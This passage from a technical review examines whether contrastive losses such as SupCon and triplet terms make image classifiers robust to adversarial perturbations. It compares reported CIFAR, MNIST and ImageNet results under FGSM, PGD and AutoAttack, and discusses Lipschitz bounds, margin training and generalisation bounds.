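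For the ordinary network, the three factors multiply to about 82. The median guaranteed distance was 0.012, while the median adversarial change that an attack found was 0.97. Most of this gap came from multiplying the layers' limits, and little came from the difference between global and local slopes. The comparison of slopes is uncertain because Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated both constants from the largest gradients they could find. If their search missed a steep region, the true global constant would be larger than their estimate.

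### Training for the ratio

Lipschitz-margin training includes in the loss a bound, L, on how much the logits can change per unit of change in the image. It calculates L layer by layer for the current network, then adds √2·c·L to every logit except the correct one before computing the usual loss, where c is the distance the user wants to guarantee. To keep the loss low, the correct logit must exceed the others by enough that no change of length c can alter the prediction. Training can achieve this by widening the gaps between logits or by lowering L. Scaling up all the logits no longer helps, because L grows with them. Estimating L takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

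On the small network, this raised the median guaranteed distance from 0.012 to 1.02, which is more than the median distance at which the attack fooled the ordinary network. Tsuzuku and colleagues concede that a slower method by Kolter and Wong gave better guarantees against L-infinity changes on the same network. That method guaranteed protection against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel for over 94% of images, whereas an L2 distance of 1.02 corresponds to about 0.036 per pixel.

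Guarantees shrank on a larger network. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and could guarantee a distance of only 0.029 for half the test images. A modified architecture raised this to 0.08 but lowered clean accuracy to 86%. Measured robustness was much higher than the guarantee. Under a C&W attack with an L2 budget of 0.5, the first network kept 55.11% accuracy, compared with 20.98% for the same network trained with ordinary weight decay. The first network's clean accuracy was about two points lower than that of the weight-decay version. The attack ran for 100 steps without restarts, so a stronger one might have lowered the 55.11%.

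Spectral norm regularisation and Parseval networks, two earlier methods that limit L by constraining the weights of individual layers, did no better than weight decay in that test. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales each feature and can undo the constraint, and to the fact that neither method encourages a larger margin.

Large-margin training aims to estimate the input margin, the smallest change to the image itself that alters the decision, without limiting the network's global Lipschitz constant, which bounds its slope everywhere. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) placed the work of Elsayed and colleagues (2018) in this group. The usual first-order estimate divides the logit gap by the length of the gap's gradient at the image. With a gap of 2 and a gradient of length 40, the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.05. This assumes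 that the slope stays the same all the way to the boundary. If the slope rises to 80 a short distance from the image, the boundary is nearer than estimated. Ding and colleagues raised this objection to first-order methods and to penalties on the slope only at the training images. They considered a limit on the global constant so strict that it harms accuracy. They judged that none of these approaches had yet achieved strong robustness.

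Their alternative, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, enlarges the input margin directly. For an image that the classifier gets right, the loss is

$$\max(0,\; d_{max} - d(x))$$

where d(x) is the input margin and $d_{max}$ is a target. Images that the classifier gets wrong receive an ordinary classification loss instead. The formula resembles the triplet loss, since both stop once a pair or an image reaches its target, but here the distance is in image space.

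The margin d(x) has no simple formula for a deep network. Ding and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that the training program can increase it by finding the shortest change that fools the classifier and lowering the loss at that point. Suppose the loss along some direction reaches the boundary value at a distance of 0.3. Lowering the loss there puts the point on the correct side, so the boundary moves beyond 0.3. To find the point, the program runs PGD with a starting budget, then searches along the resulting direction for the place where the decision flips. If PGD misses a shorter route, which it may, the program overestimates the margin.

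This also gives a new interpretation of ordinary adversarial training, which uses the same budget for every image. Training raises a lower bound on an image's margin when the budget is smaller than that margin, but only an upper bound when the budget is larger, in which case the margin itself may not increase. MMA training in effect chooses a budget for each image. Ding and colleagues report that it matched the best models trained with a carefully chosen fixed budget on CIFAR-10 and the MNIST handwritten digits. MMA is still adversarial training and runs an attack at every step, so its results don't support the idea that rearranging clean features is a sufficient defence on its own.

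Changing the final layer takes much less work. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) compares the usual linear layer with a rule that assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre in feature space. Wang shows that a feature shift of a given length usually changes the linear layer's scores by a larger fraction than it changes the distances to the centres, especially in high-dimensional spaces. He also reports that a normally trained ResNet-34 with the nearest-centre rule kept high accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's version of PGD, while the accuracy of one with a linear layer collapsed.

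The analysis takes the feature shift as given, so it does not consider L. A smaller relative change in a score also does not mean that the decision is harder to flip. Expanding the squared distance to a centre $\mu_k$ shows that choosing the nearest centre is the same as choosing the largest value of $\mu_k \cdot g(x) - \|\mu_k\|^2/2$, which is a linear layer. The nearest-centre rule and an ordinary linear classifier therefore both have flat boundaries and obey the same bound. Any real difference in robustness must come from where those boundaries lie or from differences between the two trained encoders. A measured difference might also come from an attack that works badly on distance-based scores.

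### Separation, clustering and alignment

An encoder can be flat enough only if images of different classes are far enough apart, and Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that they are. In the definition that Park and colleagues take from them, a set of images is r-separated if any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier can then give every point within r of an image that image's label without giving any point two labels. Such a classifier would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to a perturbation budget of r.

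Such a classifier need not be steep either. For two classes A and B, take

$$f(x) = \frac{dist(x, B) - dist(x, A)}{2r}$$

where dist(x, A) is the distance from x to the nearest image of class A. This function is at least 1 on every image in A and at most −1 on every image in B. Moving x by one unit changes each distance by at most one, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r. The margin is 1, and m/L comes out at r.

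In CIFAR-10, the closest training images of different classes are 0.211 apart, which gives r ≈ 0.105, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255. In CIFAR-100, the closest pair is only 0.067 apart, which gives r ≈ 0.034, barely above 8/255. The claim that classes lie several budgets apart therefore does not hold for every dataset.

Park and colleagues reply that separation is not enough. The ideal classifier above uses the distance to every image in a class, including those it has never seen, but a real one has only the training set. A new image of a cat may be far from every dog image and even farther from the cat images in the training set. They therefore add the condition that the set be R-clustered, meaning that any two images of the same class are at most 2R apart. A set is aligned if it is both R-clustered and r-separated, with r greater than R.

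The lemma concerns the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the closest training image. This classifier makes no mistakes on an aligned distribution, because every training image of the right class is within 2R of the image and every other training image is at least 2r away.

No dataset they examined is aligned in pixel space. The largest L-infinity distance within a class was 1.0 everywhere, the greatest value possible. One value that is black in one picture and white in another is enough to produce it, so this distance could hardly have given another result. The nearest-neighbour classifier was wrong on 21.08% of MNIST images, 81.77% of CIFAR-10 images and 95.47% of CIFAR-100 images. (The column of results carries the heading "accuracy", but the surrounding text describes high error rates, and the numbers make sense only as errors.)

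From this, Park and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is intrinsic to the input space, contrary to Yang and colleagues. This goes too far, because Yang and colleagues argue that an accurate and robust classifier exists, and a bad result for nearest neighbours in pixel space doesn't contradict that. The result does show that separation doesn't provide a way to find that classifier from a limited set of images, which is more useful to know when designing a loss.

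Their theorem relaxes the lemma for training images that lie close to their class centre. If the class is R-clustered and its training images lie within a smaller radius R′ of the centre, nearest-neighbour classification is always correct when r exceeds R′. The argument works when each class fills a ball of radius R. An image at the edge is then at most R + R′ from its own class's training images and at least R + 2r − R′ from those of another class.

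Without that condition, the theorem can fail. Suppose class A's images lie on a line from −10 to 10, with training images from −1 to 1, and all of class B's images lie from 13 to 15. Here R′ is 1 and r is 1.5, but a class A image at 10 is closer to class B's training images than to class A's.

To apply these results to a deep network, Park and colleagues move them from pixels to features, where a contrastive loss can produce the clustering that photographs lack. The lemma then covers attacked images only if their features also stay aligned, which assumes the robustness that one wants to prove. If alignment holds only for unaltered images, the encoder's slope comes back in. An attack of length ε moves a feature vector by at most Lε, which can bring it that much closer to another class and take it that much farther from its own. Nearest neighbours are safe as long as

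$$\varepsilon < \frac{r - R}{L}$$

With collapsed classes, R is 0 and this is the original bound again, with r in place of m.

A deep network normally ends in a linear layer, and alignment also helps this layer separate two classes. Let p be any weighted average of class A's features and q any weighted average of class B's. The weighted average squared distance between features of A and B equals ‖p − q‖² plus the variance of each set around its average. That squared distance is at least 4r², and each variance is at most 2R², so p and q are at least 2√(r² − R²) apart. Some flat boundary therefore separates the classes with a margin of at least √(r² − R²), which is 0.63 when r = 0.7 and R = 0.3. Tighter clusters do raise this guaranteed margin, as advocates of contrastive losses assume, but how far an attacker can move a feature still depends on L.

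Alignment is also far from necessary, since Park and colleagues measured badly misaligned class features in networks that label over 90% of clean images correctly. Their training method applies the contrastive loss to attacked images, so the objective includes how the encoder responds to small changes in an image.

### What generalisation bounds establish

A low loss on training images does not by itself protect new images. Generalisation bounds limit how much the loss on new images can exceed the training loss. Several researchers have derived such bounds for adversarial contrastive learning, which applies the contrastive loss to attacked images.

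Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, consider an anchor x, a positive x⁺ from the same class and a negative x⁻ from a randomly chosen class. An attacker changes the anchor to raise the loss ℓ(f(x′)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻))) as far as possible. Let C be the average of that worst-case loss and κ the chance that two randomly drawn classes are the same. Zou and Liu prove that, with high probability, a linear classifier on the trained encoder has a robust loss of at most

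$$\frac{C - \kappa\,\ell(0)}{1 - \kappa} + \frac{G}{1 - \kappa}$$

averaged over choices between two classes. The term G covers the error from having a limited training set. The main step of the proof replaces the individual positives and negatives with the average features of their classes, which cannot raise the loss because ℓ is convex. The subtraction corrects for negatives that happen to share the anchor's class. SupCon would not need it, since it uses labels to exclude them.

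With ten equally common classes and a hinge loss, κ is 0.1 and ℓ(0) is 1. If C is 0.5, the bound without G is 0.44. A wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, so the classifier gets at most 44% of attacked images wrong when choosing between two classes, compared with 50% for guessing. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, C would have to fall to 0.19. The bound concerns attacked anchors throughout, so it supports adversarial contrastive learning but gives no reason to expect robustness from a low loss on clean images.

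The term G also depends on the slope. Zou and Liu assume a limit on the size of every layer's weights, which keeps L finite. G shrinks with the square root of the number of training samples but grows with the square of the product of those limits. In a ten-layer network, doubling every limit multiplies the main part of G by about a million. Zou and Liu write that the bound becomes vacuous without such limits, because an unrestricted network can fit random labels.

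In a test on CIFAR-10 with a three-layer network, penalising the size of the weights raised accuracy under PGD from 67.67% to 69.25% at a budget of 0.01, and from 46.71% to 48.17% at 0.02. The gains are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small, and both budgets are below 8/255 (about 0.031).

Zou and Liu's bound grows in proportion to the number of negatives. Two later bounds grow only with the logarithm of that number, one in *Towards Sharper Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) and the other in *Generalization Bounds with Logarithmic Negative-Sample Dependence for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024). Going from 128 negatives to 1,024 multiplies a proportional term by 8 and a logarithmic one by about 1.4. Wen and colleagues also show that for smooth losses the error can shrink in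 inverse proportion to the number of samples, instead of its square root, if the adversarial loss on the training set reaches zero. They too assume that the similarity scores have a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the attacker's change.

A bound by Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning*, comes closest to connecting the clean contrastive loss with robustness. They bound the robust loss by a product. One factor depends on the contrastive loss on unaltered images, with positives from the anchor's class. The other is 1 plus the square root of a divergence D, which measures how much the distribution of features can change under attack:

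$$\text{robust loss} \le \sqrt{C_{clean} + A}\,\left(1 + \sqrt{D}\right)$$

A is a correction that depends on the number of negatives and how strongly the loss weights them. Contrastive training on clean images lowers the first factor but does not reduce D. D can even become infinite if each class collapses to a single point, because this divergence has no upper limit when attacked features land where no clean features lie, and even the smallest shift moves them off those points.

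The divergence also ignores class labels. Suppose there are equally many cat and dog images, and an attack swaps the two classes' features. The overall distribution would be unchanged and D would be zero, but the classifier would get every attacked image wrong. The bound can hold only if some further condition rules out such swaps, for example a limit on how far an attack can move each feature.

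## Experiments with contrastive losses and no adversarial training

To test directly whether a contrastive loss can replace adversarial training, researchers train two networks on the same unaltered images, one with cross-entropy and one with a contrastive loss, and attack both. If the architecture, data augmentation and length of training also match, any difference in robust accuracy comes from the loss.

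The result still depends on the attack, because a loss that only makes adversarial examples harder to find can raise measured accuracy as much as one that removes them.

### One-step attacks on CIFAR-100

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the threshold loss, present contrastive training as a way to learn robust features without the extra computation that adversarial training requires. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and attacked them only with FGSM. The table lists their reported accuracies.

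| Contrastive training | FGSM budget | Cross-entropy baseline | Contrastive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon with cross-entropy, no data augmentation | 0.01 | 19.7% | 20.4% |
| Finished network retrained with SupCon and cross-entropy | 0.01 | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Finished network retrained with SupCon and cross-entropy | 0.03 | 8.2% | 7.1% |
| Threshold loss with cross-entropy | 0.02 | 12.0% | 12.6% |

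The CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000 images, so these gaps represent 40 to 110 images, and in the largest the contrastive loss did worse. An accuracy of 20% on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.4 points from the choice of test images alone, and retraining the network from a different random start would add more variation. Wang and colleagues give one figure per network and mention no repeated runs. Their two cross-entropy baselines at the 0.01 budget differ by half a point, almost as much as the gains they credit to the losses.

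They conclude that SupCon helps when it is part of training from the outset, that retraining a finished network with it does not help, and that the threshold loss helps at every budget. They suggest that retraining may overfit or may fail to align the features with the contrastive objective. But they also describe the threshold-loss network as a finished baseline refined with the new loss. If so, accuracy fell slightly after retraining with SupCon and rose slightly after retraining with the threshold loss, a pattern that chance would also produce.

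Wang and colleagues describe their training inconsistently. They say they trained the baseline for ten passes through the data, retrained for ten more, and used no data augmentation. However, their loss curves run to 200 passes, and they trained some of the networks on randomly cropped and flipped images. If the shorter figure is right, a retrained network had twice as much training as its baseline. A fair comparison would also give the baseline ten more passes with cross-entropy alone, but they describe no such network.

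They also write that their method does not compromise performance on clean images, but they do not report clean accuracies. Those figures matter because a network that labels more clean images correctly will often also label more images correctly under a weak attack, even if each image is as easy to attack as before.

The perturbation budgets are also small. Wang and colleagues rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as usual. If they add the perturbation after rescaling, 0.01 is about 1.3/255 and 0.03 is about 3.8/255, less than half the usual budget. If they add it before rescaling, the two budgets are about 2.6/255 and 7.7/255. In either case, the network misclassifies four in five images after a single gradient step at the smallest budget.

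The more serious problem is that every figure in the table is only an upper bound on the share of safe images. The network that kept 20.4% under FGSM could have fewer safe images than the one that kept 19.7%, if FGSM missed more adversarial examples on it. Repeating the FGSM runs would not settle this, because they would still measure only how often FGSM succeeds. Twenty-step PGD would have needed about twenty times the computation of FGSM, which is little for 10,000 small images.

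### The same comparison under stronger attacks

As baselines for their own method, Park and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on clean images only, one with SupCon and one with cross-entropy. The table shows how many test images each network classified correctly with no attack, under 20-step PGD at 8/255, and under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Training loss | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
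|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 92.87% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SupCon | 93.44% | 17.90% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 75.05% | 0% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | SupCon | 65.99% | 0.02% | 0.08% |

On CIFAR-10, SupCon raised robust accuracy under PGD from zero to 17.90% and slightly improved clean accuracy, without using adversarial examples in training. Within the same budget, AutoAttack found adversarial examples for all but 2 of the 10,000 images. At least 17.88 of the 17.90 points therefore came from images for which PGD missed an existing adversarial example. Gradient masking can produce a gap like this between the two attacks.

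An attack with 20 gradient steps can overstate the robustness of a SupCon network by almost 18 points, so the 0.7-point gain that Wang and colleagues measured with a one-step attack could easily be spurious.

Park and colleagues' two baselines differ in more than the loss. They trained the SupCon encoder for 400 epochs and the cross-entropy network for 76, and they set SupCon's temperature to 0.5, although Khosla and colleagues had found 0.1 best. On CIFAR-100, their SupCon network is nine points less accurate on clean images than the cross-entropy network, whereas Khosla and colleagues reported a small gain, so a better-tuned SupCon network might have done better there. On CIFAR-10, SupCon matched cross-entropy on clean images but, despite its longer training, had almost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

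Nearly every network without adversarial training falls to zero accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255, so one loss could force an attacker to make changes twice as large as another does and still show no benefit. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem in a better-matched study, *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, by including much smaller budgets. They trained ResNet-50 networks for 1,000 passes over the training data with each loss and averaged the results over five training runs. All networks used the same augmentation, except that colour changes were weaker with cross-entropy. In the table, the L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all the values in an image.

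| Attack and budget | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, SupCon | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 95.5% | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 29.6% | 38.8% | 14.3% | 12.6% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 20.1% | 31.8% | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| PGD, L2 budget of 0.1 | 31.2% | 34.2% | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| PGD, L2 budget of 0.25 | 15.7% | 18.4% | 11.5% | 9.2% |
| PGD, L1 budget of 8 | 16.5% | 20.7% | 12.1% | 13.4% |
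| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 18.6% | 24.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% |

On CIFAR-10, SupCon does better under every attack, by 5.7 points under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy is almost equal and the figures are averages over five runs, so this is good evidence that the loss can make a network somewhat harder to fool with very small changes to an image.

On CIFAR-100, SupCon trails under five of the six attacks, even though it classifies more clean images correctly. Under FGSM at 8/255 it is 1.7 points behind, whereas Wang and colleagues found a small FGSM gain on the same dataset. The two experiments used different networks and budgets, so neither strictly refutes the other, but the longer and better-controlled one does not support a benefit on CIFAR-100.

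The effect of the loss therefore reverses between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have the same image size and number of training images. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images per class, so a SupCon batch contains far fewer positives for each anchor. That might explain the reversal, but Gupta and colleagues did not vary the number of classes or the batch size to test this.

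Their figures also show how much FGSM can overstate a network's robustness. The SupCon network for CIFAR-10 kept 38.8% under FGSM at 8/255 but only 24.3% under AutoAttack at 1/255, an eighth of the budget. SupCon's lead over cross-entropy was 9.2 points under FGSM and 5.7 under AutoAttack. Gupta and colleagues argue that a weaker attack such as FGSM best shows differences in sensitivity. A strong attack with a small budget also shows them, and it misses fewer adversarial examples.

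SupCon's advantage on CIFAR-10 also holds only for tiny perturbations. Doubling the AutoAttack budget to 2/255 cut its accuracy to 11.5%. At 8/255, Gupta and colleagues report 0.0% accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack for a supervised network without adversarial training. They do not name the loss used to train it, but its clean accuracy of 95.5% matches that of the SupCon network. Adversarially trained networks classify about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly at 8/255.

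### What the labels contribute

Gupta and colleagues were mainly interested in self-supervised contrastive learning, which does not use labels and so treats other images of the anchor's class as negatives. They call these images false negatives. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, each anchor has about 51 false negatives, and the loss pushes the anchor away from all of them.

The self-supervised networks in the same table did worse than both supervised kinds under every attack. With AutoAttack at 1/255, they kept 13.7% on CIFAR-10 and 8.7% on CIFAR-100. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to false negatives, which make every image repel every other and so spread the images evenly over the sphere of embeddings. Each class then covers a wide region instead of a tight cluster, which leaves more images near a boundary, where small changes can push them across.

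Gupta and colleagues measured the effect on clusters in CIFAR-10 by dividing the average distance between images of different classes by the average distance between images of the same class. The ratio was 1.98 for SupCon and 1.19 for the self-supervised loss. The last step of the argument, that wide clusters make attacks easy, has weaker support. They say that it follows intuitively and that deep classifiers are typically smooth, but it also requires a limit on the encoder's slope.

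An experiment tested the explanation by removing likely false negatives. The training program excludes an image from the anchor's negatives if the similarity between their embeddings exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts high, because similarities are a poor guide to class early in training, and falls as the embeddings improve. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 when the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.7.

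| Training | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.7% | 4.3% |
| Self-supervised, likely false negatives removed | 93.5% | 33.6% | 19.3% | 8.7% |
| SupCon | 95.5% | 38.8% | 24.3% | 11.5% |

Removing false negatives closed more than half of the gap to SupCon under each attack. Better clean accuracy does not explain the gain. Gupta and colleagues reimplemented two earlier methods for handling false negatives, which reached higher clean accuracies of 94.9% and 95.1% but only 14.7% and 15.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255. The experiment supports the link between false negatives and vulnerability, but it does not show that wide clusters connect the two.

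The difference between the two datasets is also consistent with this explanation. A random CIFAR-100 batch contains only a tenth as many false negatives per anchor as a CIFAR-10 batch, so the self-supervised loss should trail SupCon by less on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack, SupCon kept 25% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the self-supervised network kept 15%. On CIFAR-100, they kept 16% and 13%.

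Publicly available ImageNet networks give a less controlled comparison, since their developers trained them in different ways. Under AutoAttack at a budget of only 0.25/255, an ordinary supervised ResNet-50 had 16.16% accuracy. SimCLR, a standard self-supervised contrastive method, had 4.41%. BYOL, which uses neither labels nor negatives, had 17.34%, although its clean accuracy was about two points below the supervised network's. SwAV, which has no contrastive loss but still forces images to spread evenly over the embedding space, had 10.81%. These results fit the view that the even spread makes networks less robust, and they suggest that training without labels does not by itself have this effect.

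Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, ran a similar comparison with 20-step PGD. They trained ResNet-50 networks for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and plotted accuracy against the budget. They too found the self-supervised contrastive loss less robust than SupCon or cross-entropy. Combining it with either loss improved robustness, so even partial use of labels helped. They do not claim that SupCon is more robust than cross-entropy.

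In a further test, they attacked the encoder alone with 40 steps of PGD on the contrastive training loss, which targeted the embedding rather than the predicted label. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the SupCon network had 30.3% accuracy under this attack and the self-supervised network 19.58%. This 10.7-point gap is not much wider than the gap in clean accuracy (93.56% against 84.27%). SupCon kept 32% of its clean accuracy and the self-supervised network 23%. On CIFAR-100 these shares were nearly equal, at 11% and 9%.

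The encoder attack is also too indirect to show how robust the classifier is. At 16/255, the SupCon network still labelled 10.06% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, almost exactly what guessing among ten classes would give. An attack that scrambles the features should produce about that accuracy, because some images will still get the right label by chance. An attack aimed at the label can push accuracy far below chance, as AutoAttack did with Park and colleagues' networks at half the perturbation budget.

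Whichever attack they used, these experiments show that labels help a contrastive loss, but not that a contrastive loss helps a classifier that already uses labels. The false-negative explanation does not help in choosing between SupCon and cross-entropy, because ordinary cross-entropy training has no false negatives either. The only closely matched comparison of the two losses favours a different one on each dataset.

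### Noise, blur and weather

SupCon has a clearer record against ordinary image corruption than against adversarial examples. Researchers usually measure robustness to corruption with ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated fog, each at five strengths. The 1.4-point gain that Khosla and colleagues reported for SupCon comes from this test.

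Resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to attack, because an attacker can choose the direction of every change. Suppose that changing any one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by a fixed amount raises or lowers the loss by one unit. An attacker who changes every value in the direction that raises the loss increases it by 3,072 units. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the loss typically changes by √3072, or about 55 units. The attacker therefore changes the loss about 55 times as much as random noise of the same size does.

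Results on corrupted images also depend heavily on data augmentation. Gupta and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks on ImageNet-C and found that SimCLR's accuracy fell by 33% more than the supervised network's and SwAV's by 12% more, while BYOL did about as well as the supervised network. SimCLR did comparatively well on changes of brightness and contrast, which were among the random augmentations used to train it. The comparison did not include SupCon. Contrastive methods usually use stronger augmentation than cross-entropy training does, so a gain on corrupted images may come partly from the augmentation rather than the loss.

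"Robustness" can also mean that a model stays accurate when the augmentation used in training changes. In *Variational Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Wang and colleagues claim that their variant of SupCon is more robust in this sense. The variant also raised accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 78.72% to 79.36%, but neither result involves adversarial attacks.

Adversarial robustness is easy to confuse with robustness to common image corruptions. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) write that supervised contrastive learning has crucial advantages over cross-entropy in adversarial robustness, and they recommend it for safety-critical uses. One of the two works they cite for this is the original SupCon paper, whose robustness result is on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of common corruptions.

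Their own experiments test something closer to corruption robustness. They used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions behind a prediction, and measured how similar the map stayed after they added random noise to the image. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the similarity was 0.61 with SupCon, 0.39 with the triplet loss (the other contrastive loss they tried) and 0.38 with cross-entropy, where 1 means an identical map. On CIFAR-10 the gap was much smaller, with 0.57 for SupCon and 0.54 for cross-entropy. On the ImageNet subset, the SupCon networks had also trained on randomly blurred and recoloured images, while the cross-entropy networks had trained only with crops and flips.

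## Experiments that add contrastive terms to adversarial training

A contrastive loss on clean images does not limit how far an attacker can move a feature vector. Including attacked images in the loss adds that limit, but requires running an attack at every training step. The fair test is to train the same network adversarially with and without the contrastive term. Plain adversarial training already yields a network that classifies about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack at 8/255, so only the difference from that baseline can be attributed to the contrastive term. That difference depends on the attack and on how well the researchers trained the baseline.

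### Triplets with an attacked anchor

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, plotted the feature vectors of attacked images. In an undefended network, lorries that an attack had turned into "birds" sat in the middle of the bird cluster. Adversarial training moved some of them out, but most stayed inside. Mao and colleagues therefore added a triplet term that pulls an attacked image towards its true class and pushes it away from the nearest wrong one:

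$$L = CE(x'_a, y) + \lambda_1 \max\left(0,\; D(x'_a, x_p) - D(x'_a, x_n) + m\right) + \lambda_2 N$$

The anchor $x'_a$ is an attacked image, the positive $x_p$ is a random clean image of the same class, and the negative $x_n$ is a clean image of another class. D is 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity of two encoder feature vectors, and N is the sum of the lengths of the three feature vectors. To save computation, the attack that produces $x'_a$ raises only the cross-entropy loss, not the triplet term.

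A random negative is usually too easy, meaning that it is already farther from the anchor than the positive is by more than the margin. Suppose distance is one minus similarity, the attacked anchor has a similarity of 0.6 to its positive, and the margin is 0.1. A negative at similarity 0.2 gives 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.3, so the loss is zero and the triplet has no effect on training. A negative at similarity 0.7 gives a loss of 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2. Mao and colleagues choose the negative nearest to the anchor within a small batch rather than the whole training set, because a full search would take too long and very hard negatives slow down training.

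The table compares their networks with networks trained by plain adversarial training. The perturbation budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64×64 photographs.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 restarts | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.24% | 93.87% | 96.66% |
| MNIST | Adversarial with triplets | 99.52% | 96.79% | 97.25% |
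| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 87.14% | 45.21% | 46.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial with triplets | 86.21% | 50.03% | 50.69% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 44.77% | 19.25% | 17.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial with triplets | 40.89% | 20.47% | 17.48% |

The gain of 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 is large for a change to the loss alone. On Tiny ImageNet, the gain under C&W, the more damaging attack, is 0.14 points, and clean accuracy falls by almost four points. The gain also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, triplets added 0.55 points under PGD and 0.10 under C&W.

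Restarting the attack from 20 random points changed the ranking of the CIFAR-10 defences. With one start, a version with random negatives scored 49.94%, 4.2 points above plain adversarial training. With 20 starts it fell to 45.55%, only 0.3 points above. Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method that penalises differences between the logits of a clean image and its attacked copy, led plain adversarial training by 2.8 points with one start and 0.8 with 20. The version with nearest negatives lost 1.6 points and kept its lead. With one start alone, the choice of negative would have appeared to make little difference to robustness.

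Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, the lead shrank from 4.8 points to 3.4. Croce and Hein measured 47.41% accuracy for the triplet network and 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has the same clean accuracy as the baseline in the table.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training with Triplet Loss*, independently used an attacked image as the anchor but chose the positive and negative differently. The positive is the original, unaltered image. The negative comes from the class that the network mistook the attacked image for, so an attacked cat classified as "dog" is pushed away from real dogs. They measure distance as the largest difference between corresponding entries of the last layer's outputs, and they also train on clean images.

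They tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a two-class set of cats and dogs. Their plots show lower error than plain adversarial training when the attack at test time is of the same type as in training. But networks trained with gradient-sign attacks such as FGSM had almost no resistance to C&W. Mixing both types of attack in training gave more even protection. A triplet term evidently does not make up for a weak attack in training, since it only arranges the adversarial examples that the attack finds.

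Li and colleagues also added their triplet term to existing defences, including thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones so that the attacker has no useful gradient. On CIFAR-10, the error rate under a gradient attack adapted to this encoding fell from 20.9% to 13.4%. If the attack used the usual perturbation budget, the resulting robust accuracy of 86.6% would be well above that of the best model on RobustBench today. However, Li and colleagues write that other researchers had already broken defences of this kind, so the figure is weak evidence of the triplet term's effect.

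### Which images to compare

A triplet uses one positive and one negative, while SupCon uses the whole batch. Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, replaced SupCon's second random view of each image with an attacked copy. Every clean image and every attacked copy serves as an anchor in turn. The contrastive loss is one of three terms:

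$$L = L_{AT} + \lambda_{SCL} L_{SCL} + \lambda_{VAT} L_{VAT}$$

$L_{AT}$ is the cross-entropy on clean and attacked images. $L_{VAT}$ penalises the difference between the predictions for an image and its attacked copy, much as TRADES does. All three terms train the network together, so the final layer has no separate training stage.

Researchers use ablations, removing one part of a method at a time, to measure what each term contributes. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. WideResNet-34-10 is a much larger network than the other two.

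| Network | $L_{AT}$ only | With contrastive term | With prediction penalty | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 36.1% | 34.7% | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.81% | 50.31% | 49.39% | 49.66% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 51.12% | 52.80% | 51.87% | 52.53% |

On ResNet-20, the contrastive term alone lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 points, and increasing its weight lowered it further. The prediction penalty accounted for 3.9 of the full method's 5.9-point gain. On the two other networks, the contrastive term alone raised robust accuracy by 1.5 and 1.7 points, and adding the penalty made the results slightly worse.

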